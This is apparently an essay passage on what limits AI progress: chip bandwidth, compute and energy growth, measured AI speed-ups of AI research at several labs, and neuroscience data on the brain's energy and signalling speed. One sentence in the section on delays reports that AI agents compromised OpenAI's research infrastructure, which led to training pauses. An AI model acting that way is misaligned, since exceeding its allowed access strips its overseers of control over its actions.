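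A B200 reads 8 trillion bytes per second. If a model uses 100 billion 4-bit parameters for each token, the chip has to read 50 billion bytes. This takes 6.25 milliseconds, so a single chip can produce at most 160 tokens per second. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the parameters could read them in 0.8 milliseconds, but they would have to exchange results at every layer.

These exchanges set a speed limit that adding chips cannot remove. If each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, the figure Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used for training runs, then a model with 100 blocks and two multiplications per block needs at least 1.8 milliseconds per token. It therefore cannot exceed about 560 tokens per second. An H100's clock completes about three million cycles in 1.8 milliseconds. This rough calculation is for an imaginary model, and a smaller model or faster connections would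 raise the limit.

The arithmetic takes very little of this time. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* estimates that a chip serving few users performs one or two FLOP for each byte it reads, although it is designed for 200 to 300. From NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, to Rubin, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast, while memory became only 11 times as fast. For a model that reads the same number of bytes per token, serial speed has therefore grown far less than FLOP per second.

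According to Tom's Hardware, serving many users at once keeps the arithmetic units busier because the chip reads each parameter only once for the whole batch. The chip still reads a separate cache for every user, which is one reason large batches are slower for each user. Much the same hardware can therefore run a few fast AI workers or a larger number of slow ones.

Useful output can grow faster than FLOP because it also depends heavily on memory and connections. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that the B200's generation produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H100's on one model. The B200 performs only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit FLOP per joule as the H100. The 50-fold figure is a vendor's best case, but if it is roughly right, most of the gain came from memory, links between chips, lower precision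 and software. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total capacity of all AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The growth of installed computing power

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown much faster than the efficiency of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. The amount chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales are counted. These figures are based on chip sales and rated speeds, so they measure the chips' peak performance.

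Most of the growth in computing power comes from using more electricity. Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months over the same period, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of 1.4 matches the 40% yearly gain in efficiency.

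AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. This total closely tracks spending on chips, because computation per watt has improved about as fast as computation per dollar, so a dollar's worth of chips still uses about the same amount of power. The grid has to supply that power, and Epoch AI notes that without enough of it the chips would sit in warehouses.

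Chip production also has bottlenecks. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors and joins them to their memory in a single package. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three other firms make most of the memory. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest part of this chain, which in late 2025 was probably high-bandwidth memory.

Computing power cannot keep growing at its present pace until chips reach the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated. They put the world's yearly energy use at about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, an average of 16,000 gigawatts, or about 530 times the capacity of AI data centers at the end of 2025. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year and computing power grew 3.3-fold per year, AI data centers would need as much energy as the world uses now by about 2033. If computing power grew 2.5-fold per year with the same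 efficiency gains, they would need that much by about 2036, still several years before even the 16-bit gap closed.

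## Measurements of the AI development cycle

Developers also keep finding better ways to use the computers they have, and AI systems now do part of that work. *When AI Builds AI*, written by Newman, Khan and colleagues after a workshop in July 2025, reports that observers disagree about what this means. Some see a step toward fully automated AI research, and others see one more software tool. Measurements from 2026 fall between these views. At the company that outsiders have studied most closely, AI has probably sped up progress by a factor of somewhat less than two, and people still direct the research.

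### How long one round takes

An improvement in AI can feed back into AI research through several loops, which differ greatly in length. The times below are rough.

| What improves | Time for one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | seconds to days | running and testing the new version |
| The model, by further training | weeks to months | trial-and-error practice and testing |
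| The model, by a full training run | three months or more | a large, fixed amount of computation |
| Chip design | about two years | design, manufacture and testing |
| Chipmaking process | a decade or more | new machines and materials |

The chip figure is the time between NVIDIA's recent chip generations. For the last row, extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, took over thirty years to go from first experiments to mass production.

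Release dates give a rough check on the second row. Epoch AI dates the release of OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), to September 2024. The stronger o1 followed 96 days later, and o3 came 120 days after that. These intervals only approximate generation times, because developers work on several models at once and their staff can use a model before its release.

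The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code per day in late 2025 as in 2021–2024. The ratio rose to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and to eight in the second. Kwa (2026) associates the first jump with a new model, Mythos Preview. If that is right, the model affected work on its successors within about three months.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

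| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The AI agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

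How much agents speed up research depends on more than their success rate. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.85 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real gain could be smaller, because people spend time giving instructions and checking results, or larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone.

An earlier report with the same main title, which OpenAI published in September, gives more detail. By mid-August the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, but the company's computing power had also grown. Posts to a channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help had declined, which suggests agents had taken over some troubleshooting. Very little of the agents' output was high-level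 planning.

For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures do, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

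METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measure, tried to estimate the overall speed-up directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They compared how fast Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores, grew before and after October 2025.

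According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

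METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public estimates have been slightly lower. In August it described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

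Kwa, a METR researcher, reached a similar figure from the amount of code, though this is a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, research output then rises as the square root of code output, so eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work than the model assumes.

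The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa arrives at an estimate of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

More productive researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI analyst Ryan Greenblatt:

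speed of progress = (researcher productivity)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

If computing power stays constant, multiplying productivity by 2.5 makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches the figure derived from METR's assessment, although both figures have wide margins of error.

These methods are more convincing than asking researchers how much AI helps them. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about as much.

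### Google DeepMind and the test of invention

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research, although AI was automating some components, with people still involved.

On November 29, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot while the overall rate of progress stays the same. But Kavukcuoglu's statement came from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and it does not establish that progress has accelerated.

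*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI on a harder part of research. Two AI models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and both failed.

This is only one problem, so it is weak evidence of how often AI could make smaller discoveries. Still, it fits the pattern inside the companies, where agents do much of the coding and monitoring but little of the work of deciding what to try. If AI speeds up only coding and monitoring, deciding what to try remains a bottleneck.

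### The falling cost of a given performance

Epoch AI also estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

Genewein and colleagues quote the 13-fold rate along with an earlier estimate of 5- to 10-fold. They attribute at least a fourfold yearly fall to better hardware and algorithms. The rest comes from serving users more efficiently and from price competition, and may not continue at the same pace.

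The price of a fixed level of performance determines how many AI workers of a given ability a budget can pay for. If that price falls at the 13-fold annual rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 workers today would pay for 13,000 a year from now. The fall in price does not measure how much the best model has improved.

Training algorithms have improved more slowly than prices have fallen. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls three- to sixfold a year, so efficiency doubles every 4.6 to 7.6 months. People did most of the research behind these gains, so rapid gains alone are not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

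### Delays that faster thinking does not remove

Faster researchers shorten only the parts of a round spent thinking. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and six months to manufacture and test. Designers who worked ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to just under eight, and infinitely fast designers would still need six. A wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps, and how long some of them take depends on how fast materials react or cool. AI may find quicker processes, but it has to test them in a real factory.

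Construction causes similar delays. A data center needs concrete, transformers and a connection to the grid, and concrete takes time to set even with better plans. Robots could eventually speed up construction, but they would have to be manufactured first.

A training run takes place entirely inside computers. If it needs a fixed number of operations on a fixed set of chips, it takes the same time however clever its designers are. The same is true of the experiments that lead up to it. Greenblatt's formula leaves out this limit, so it implies that researchers who worked a million times as fast on the same computers would make progress 2,000 times as fast. That is not credible if an important experiment takes a month to run.

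Safety measures can also lengthen a round. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might be capable of hacking. In the workloads OpenAI analyzed, the computing power assigned to the Astra models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that power to other models. The restrictions therefore delayed work on Astra much more than they reduced total training.

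### Whether training can get shorter

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the length of training runs need not stop such an explosion. Developers can make some improvements without retraining a model from scratch, for instance by running it more efficiently or training it further. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a new model, and developers can use part of that saving to finish training sooner.

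For example, a developer might start with a 90-day training run on a fixed set of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the developer could split the gain equally, shortening the run by a factor of 1.4 and using 1.4 times as much effective compute. After ten doublings, the run would take less than three days and use 32 times as much effective compute as the original. Signal delays would not prevent this, because the shorter run performs fewer actual operations.

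If each run brought one such doubling, infinitely many runs would take a total of only about 307 days. That would satisfy Ord's condition that the generation times have a finite sum, but only if each round consisted entirely of training. Developers also have to test each model, put it to work and learn from its mistakes. If those steps took a week, every round would take at least a week. Algorithmic efficiency must also have a limit, after which runs could not get shorter without more or faster chips.

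Eth and Davidson accept that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion, since a gain used to shorten training cannot also be used to improve the model. They also accept that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back research, but they doubt that either obstacle would prevent an explosion. This is a reasonable argument against treating three months as a fixed minimum, although nobody has yet observed a long series of ever-shorter training runs that each produced a better model.

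### Several growth laws fit the record

AI progress sped up before AI agents did much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and developers began using more reinforcement learning.

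*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier data on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted the later data. Three measures showed acceleration. The best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several curves that keep accelerating also did well. The fourth measure, in which models had only five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

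One of the measures is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on its plot means that task length is growing exponentially.

The choice of curve strongly affects forecasts. Suppose a year brings as much progress as two earlier years did. If the rate doubled at the start of the year and then stayed constant, the next year will bring the same amount again. If the rate started at the old level and rose exponentially, the next year will bring about seven old years' worth. If it started at the old level and rose along a hyperbola, progress would reach infinity at the end of the next year. More frequent data would help distinguish these cases, but models are released only every few months and their scores are noisy.

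Measuring the feedback would be more informative than extending the progress curve. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast while the feedback is fading, or still look ordinary when the feedback is already growing.

Studying one company at a time could miss growth that comes from companies learning from one another. An extended version of Burtsev's model includes this effect. Suppose an extra gain at either of two companies leads to a gain 0.7 times as large in that company's next cycle and 0.4 times as large at the other. The gain would fade if either company worked alone, but the combined gain across both companies grows by 10% each cycle.

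## Measurements of the brain's energy, wiring and speed

An animal has to find food for every joule its brain uses, so natural selection has favored economical brains for hundreds of millions of years. The human brain might therefore be close to the best possible computer, or only to the best that living cells allow. Most of the measurements are relevant to the second possibility, because they compare the brain with other arrangements of the same parts.

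### Where 20 watts go

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses an estimate that a young adult's brain consumes 77 milligrams of glucose a minute. Each milligram yields 15.6 joules, which accounts for the brain's 20 watts. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), Jamadar and colleagues reviewed scans of glucose use and blood flow and found that a brain working on a demanding task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one, which is about one extra watt.

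Scans cannot show how much of this energy each process inside a cell uses, so researchers calculate it. Cells convert glucose into ATP, a small molecule that powers most of their work. One ATP molecule releases about 8 × 10<sup>-20</sup> joules, or 28 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Neurons use much of their ATP to pump out the sodium ions that flow in whenever they signal, with one ATP molecule used for every three ions.

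David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used this ratio in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They used rodent anatomy and physiology to estimate how many ions enter cells during each kind of signal, converted the ions to ATP and added up the results for an average neuron firing four times a second. Their total was about 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* gives measurements of 33 to 50 for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The estimate agrees fairly well with these measurements, although nobody has measured the average firing rate accurately.

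*Synaptic energy use and supply* (2012), by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell, later revised the estimates of how the brain's energy is divided among its uses, and *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives the new shares.

| Use of signaling energy | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulses, the voltage pulses that travel along a neuron | 47% | 22% |
| Currents that synapses cause in the receiving neuron | 34% | about 50% |
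| Keeping neurons charged and ready to fire | 13% | 20% |
| Other signaling costs | 6% | about 8% |

The brain also uses energy for processes other than signaling. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* says that signaling takes nearly 75% of the energy used by gray matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to information processing. They blocked non-signaling processes one at a time in slices of rat brain and measured the change in oxygen use. Rebuilding the cells' two kinds of internal scaffolding accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for 18%. The rats were still growing, so adult brains may use less energy for these processes.

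### How few neurons can fire at once

Lennie worked in the other direction, starting from the measured energy use of the human cortex and calculating how much firing it could support:

1. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ATP molecules a minute, and half of them power the sodium pumps.
2. Keeping the cells charged takes 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which leaves about 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> for impulses and their effects.
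3. Each impulse takes 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> ATP molecules of pumping, mostly for currents at the thousands of synapses it reaches.
4. Shared among 19 billion neurons, the supply allows each an average of 0.16 impulses per second, or one every six seconds.

If a strong signal is ten impulses in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, and only if all the others stay silent. The cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if its neurons averaged 1.8 impulses per second, and more than the whole body if they averaged 13.

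The figure of 0.16 impulses per second is sensitive to its assumptions because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If keeping the cells charged took 20% less energy than Lennie assumed, the sustainable rate would rise by about two-thirds. When Lennie changed several assumptions to favor a higher rate, the result was 0.94 impulses per second, which is six times as high but still very low. The conclusion that most of the cortex must be quiet most of the time is therefore much more certain than the exact ratio. This conclusion also means that the energy supply, rather than the top speed of a neuron, limits how much of the cortex can work at once.

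### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert divided the budget by function, into communication and computation, instead of by cell process. As Balasubramanian (2021) explains in *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation transforms inputs into an output, as a neuron does when it combines signals from many others.

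*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, published in its final form in 2021, estimates that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Similarly, moving a number in a computer chip often takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it.

But the ratio depends heavily on how the energy is divided between communication and computation. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) estimated it at just over 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used another definition of computation and attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of about 50,000. In the 2021 division, impulses and the release of chemical transmitters count as communication. If the same division applied to the revised rodent budget, where half of the signaling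 energy goes to currents in the receiving neuron, communication would use no more energy than computation. The figure of 35 therefore comes from one model, and nobody has measured it directly.

### The energy cost of a bit

In 1998, Laughlin and colleagues calculated how much energy cells in a blowfly's eye use per bit of information. They recorded the voltage in single cells while the fly watched a flickering light. They calculated the information rate in bits per second from the ratio of signal to random noise, and the rate of ATP use from the flow of ions. They then divided the rate of ATP use by the information rate to get the ATP used per bit.

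| Route | ATP molecules per bit | Joules per bit | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemical synapse | 10<sup>4</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>-16</sup> | about 300,000 |
| A whole photoreceptor or the next cell in line | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>-14</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>-13</sup> | 30 million to 300 million |

(The review *Brain activity and cognition* equates 10,000 ATP molecules with 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules, which is about 60 times too high.)

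A synapse uses less energy per bit partly because it carries so little information. A channel with P times as much signal power as noise power can carry at most ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + P) bits per use, so one bit needs P = 3 and two bits need P = 15. If energy rises in proportion to P, two weak channels carrying one bit each use 6 units of energy, while a single strong channel uses 15 for the same two bits. When energy is scarce but space is plentiful, it is more efficient to use many weak, noisy connections in parallel, as the brain does.

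The same effect appears across species. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (2007) compared four kinds of fly whose photoreceptors carry between about 200 and 1,000 bits per second in bright light. The faster cells used more energy per bit. Within each species, the energy used per bit fell by a factor of three to ten from dim to bright light, because a photoreceptor uses a good deal of energy even in the dark and brighter light spreads this fixed amount over more bits.

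### Is the design economical?

A nerve impulse has a clear theoretical minimum. The cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and sodium ions have to carry in enough charge to swing its voltage by about 0.1 volts. A square centimeter of membrane has a capacitance C of about 10<sup>-6</sup> farads, and each ion carries a charge e of 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> coulombs. With three ions per ATP molecule, the minimum is

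CΔV/3e = (10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1)/(3 × 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ATP molecules per square centimeter.

Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this minimum by four, as experiments on squid suggested. In the squid's giant axon (an axon is a neuron's output fiber), potassium ions start to flow out while sodium is still flowing in, which cancels much of the incoming charge. Strickland (2009) reported in *How Does the Brain Use So Much Energy?* that the squid work had misled researchers about the efficiency of neurons for 70 years. In mammals the two flows overlap much less. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the amount of sodium that enters is only 25% above the minimum.

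That figure comes from pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. In the same 2009 experiments, Carter and Bean found that neurons specialized for rapid firing let in twice the minimum amount of sodium. Their impulses are so short that the sodium channels have not fully closed when the voltage falls, so the cells use extra energy to fire faster. Lennie's calculation used the higher squid factor. Replacing it with the pyramidal-cell figure lowers the estimated energy per impulse by about a quarter and raises the sustainable rate from 0.16 to roughly 0.2 impulses per second.

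The minimum assumes a fatty membrane in salt water that works by letting ions through. For one centimeter of axon 0.3 micrometers thick, the average thickness in Lennie's data, the minimum is 20 million ATP molecules, or 1.6 × 10<sup>-12</sup> joules. This is more than 500 million times the Landauer limit, and slightly more than a chip uses to charge and discharge a centimeter of wire. A signal in the wire also travels tens of millions of times as fast as an impulse in the axon. An impulse can therefore be within 25% of the minimum for a cell and still be far from the limits set by physics.

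Synapses look wasteful at first, because many impulses that reach one fail to release any transmitter. Lennie assumed that half fail. But the receiving neuron has thousands of inputs and a single output that can carry only a little information, so most of what perfectly reliable synapses delivered would be lost anyway. Levy and Baxter calculated in 2002 that the most energy-efficient failure rate is about

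f = 4<sup>−H</sup>

where H is the information, in bits, that the neuron's output can carry in one short interval. A neuron with a 5% chance of firing in each interval has H = 0.29, so about two-thirds of transmissions should fail. This is within the range that physiologists observe. The result depends on treating the neuron as a device that maximizes information per joule, which is an assumption about what evolution favored.

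Padamsey and colleagues (2022) tested the tradeoff more directly by restricting the food of mice and recording from their visual cortex. The currents at synapses shrank and used 29% less ATP, but other changes in the neurons kept their firing rates normal. The energy saving made the neurons less precise. They responded to a 32% wider range of line orientations, and the mice were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Leptin, a hormone that signals the size of the body's fat reserves, restored the precision. At least in mice, then, greater precision in the cortex takes more energy, and the brain adjusts how much it uses.

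### Wire length

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all their connections. Most of the neurons sit in 11 clusters along the body, which could be arranged in 39,916,800 orders. Cherniak checked them all in the 1990s and found that the actual order needs the least wiring.

In later tests that moved single neurons, the worm's layout was further from optimal. In 2006, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii calculated the positions that would minimize wiring for 279 of the worm's neurons. Most were close to the neurons' real positions, but some were far away. The same year, Kaiser and Hilgetag cut the worm's total wire length by 48% by letting a computer swap neurons freely. Swapping 95 areas of the macaque cortex cut its wire length by 32%.

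When Kaiser and Hilgetag replaced the long connections with the shortest possible ones, signals had to pass through more neurons. Each additional neuron adds delay and noise, so a brain that minimized wire alone would be slower. It is hard to say how much of the extra wire this explains, because one can make almost any layout look optimal by adding the right goals afterward.

Thicker wires carry signals faster, but they take up room and push everything else farther apart. In Chklovskii and colleagues' model of the gray matter, delays are shortest when wiring fills three-fifths of the volume. They tested this prediction in 2002 and found about that fraction under the microscope.

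Evolutionary history also makes some nerves longer than they need to be. The nerve that controls the larynx runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a major artery and comes back up the neck. This route was direct in a fish-like ancestor, but in a giraffe it is a detour of several meters. Evolution has never removed the detour because each small change to the embryo had to leave a working animal.

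### Why nerve signals are slow

An impulse lasts about a millisecond because it depends on proteins in the membrane, including sodium channels, that have to change shape to open and close. After each impulse, the sodium channels need another millisecond or so to recover, which limits even the fastest neurons to roughly 1,000 impulses per second. At a synapse, the arriving impulse triggers the release of a chemical, which drifts across a gap and opens channels on the other side. This adds half a millisecond or more.

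Travel along the axon usually takes longer. Each patch of membrane has to charge the next one through the salty fluid inside the axon, which conducts electricity far worse than copper. A thicker axon has less resistance, so it carries impulses faster. In a bare axon, speed rises only as the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the cross-section. Many vertebrate axons have a fatty wrapping called myelin, which lets the impulse jump from one gap in the wrapping to the next. In these axons, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes only four times the cross-section.

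The table uses the rules of thumb that a signal travels at one meter per second along a bare axon one micrometer thick, and at six meters per second for each micrometer of thickness along a myelinated axon.

| Axon | Diameter in micrometers | Speed | Time to travel 10 centimeters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, inside the cortex | 0.3 | 0.5 meters per second | 180 milliseconds |
| Squid giant axon, bare | 500 | 22 meters per second | 4.5 milliseconds |
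| Myelinated, thin | 1 | 6 meters per second | 17 milliseconds |
| Myelinated, thickest in the body | 20 | 120 meters per second | 0.8 milliseconds |

Myelin is an example of a new design overcoming a limit of an older one. A squid needs an axon half a millimeter thick to carry signals as fast as a vertebrate's myelinated axon less than a hundredth as wide. Metal wires would be far faster still, but animals have never evolved them.

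### Larger brains and denser ones

A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume and, at the same density, eight times as many neurons. Signals must travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so each long myelinated axon must be twice as thick as well as twice as long, which gives it eight times the volume. If the number of long axons grew in proportion to the number of neurons, they would need 64 times the space in a brain only eight times as big.

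Most axons stay thin in larger brains, so their signals arrive later. Only a small minority are thick enough to avoid this delay. Wang and colleagues compared axons in species from shrews to whales in 2008 and found that the fastest ones carry signals across the neocortex in one to five milliseconds, whatever the animal's size. Ringo and colleagues estimated in 1994 that a signal between the two halves of the human brain typically takes more than 25 milliseconds. They suggested that this delay encourages each half to specialize, because a task that needs fast exchanges works better on one side.

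The volume of wiring still grows faster than the volume it connects. In measurements that Zhang and Sejnowski collected in 2000, a 1,000-fold increase in gray matter comes with about a 5,000-fold increase in white matter, the tissue made up of long axons. *Beyond scaling* attributes this to the shape of the cortex, a flat sheet whose distant points have to connect through the space beneath it. The paper describes several ways around the problem. Rodents mostly stay small, primates connect a smaller fraction of their neurons over long distances, and birds do not use a layered sheet.

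Energy use per neuron varies much less among mammals than their brain sizes would suggest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that the results differed by only 40%. A brain's energy needs therefore grow roughly in proportion to its number of neurons.

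Birds use much less energy per neuron than mammals, so this constancy among mammals does not reflect a biological minimum. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons and found about twice as many in the brains of parrots and songbirds as in primate brains of the same mass. Some large parrots and crows have as many neurons in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains. In 2022, von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in awake pigeons and found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron.

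Bird neurons are smaller and closer together than those of mammals, so their signals travel shorter distances. A pigeon neuron may do less than a human one, and nobody has measured useful work per joule in both. Still, crows and parrots solve problems about as well as many monkeys, which makes it doubtful that mammals have the most compact or economical brain that cells can form.

### Ten bits per second

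Human behavior carries far less information than the nervous system behind it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that behavior carries about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, and English text is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. Meister told The Transmitter that this rate amounts to choosing among about 1,000 possible strings of letters each second.

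The method excludes variation that does not matter to the task, such as how hard the typist strikes a key. Zheng and Meister applied it to measurements from nearly a century of laboratory work and competitions.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (record) | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
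| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The cube and card results show that finger speed is not the main limit, because the times in those two rows include only the time spent looking. A deck of cards can be in about 2<sup>226</sup> different orders, and the record holder memorized the order of one deck in 12.74 seconds.

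The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million. Zheng and Meister therefore estimate that behavior uses about one bit in every 100 million that the senses gather. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is about the same rate as a whole person's behavior.

Several of the rates depend on what one counts. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech is measured at the level of sounds, while at the level of words speech carries about 13 bits per second, according to *What Needs to be Known* (2025). Zheng and Meister consider most of their estimates reliable to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough when the gap to be explained is a factor of 100 million.

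A more serious criticism is that the method counts only deliberate, task-related choices. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, for 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This overstates the information needed for control, because a joint's position largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later, but correcting for this would probably still leave more than 10 bits per second.

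The estimate also doesn't measure how much computation goes into a choice. A chess player with 30 legal moves who thinks for ten minutes produces at most 4.9 bits, or 0.008 bits per second. By this measure, the player works a thousand times more slowly than a typist who copies text without thinking about it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) accordingly describes the quantity as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10 bits per second gives two joules per bit, more than a quadrillion times the energy per bit at a fly's synapse. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how efficiently the brain thinks.

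Zheng and Meister find it harder to explain why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining thousands at once would be a great advantage. Noisy neurons do not explain this limit, since single neurons are quite precise. A shortage of neurons does not explain it either, since a fruit fly flies, navigates, fights and courts with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Energy limits the brain's total activity, but Lennie points out that this alone does not restrict the brain to one or a few tasks.

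The first brains may have steered small animals toward food. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it needed to make only one decision at a time, and human thought may have inherited this limit. If this speculative proposal is right, the limit comes from the history of animals and would not apply to a mind with a different origin.

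## Is the brain near the limit? Calculations and the dispute over them

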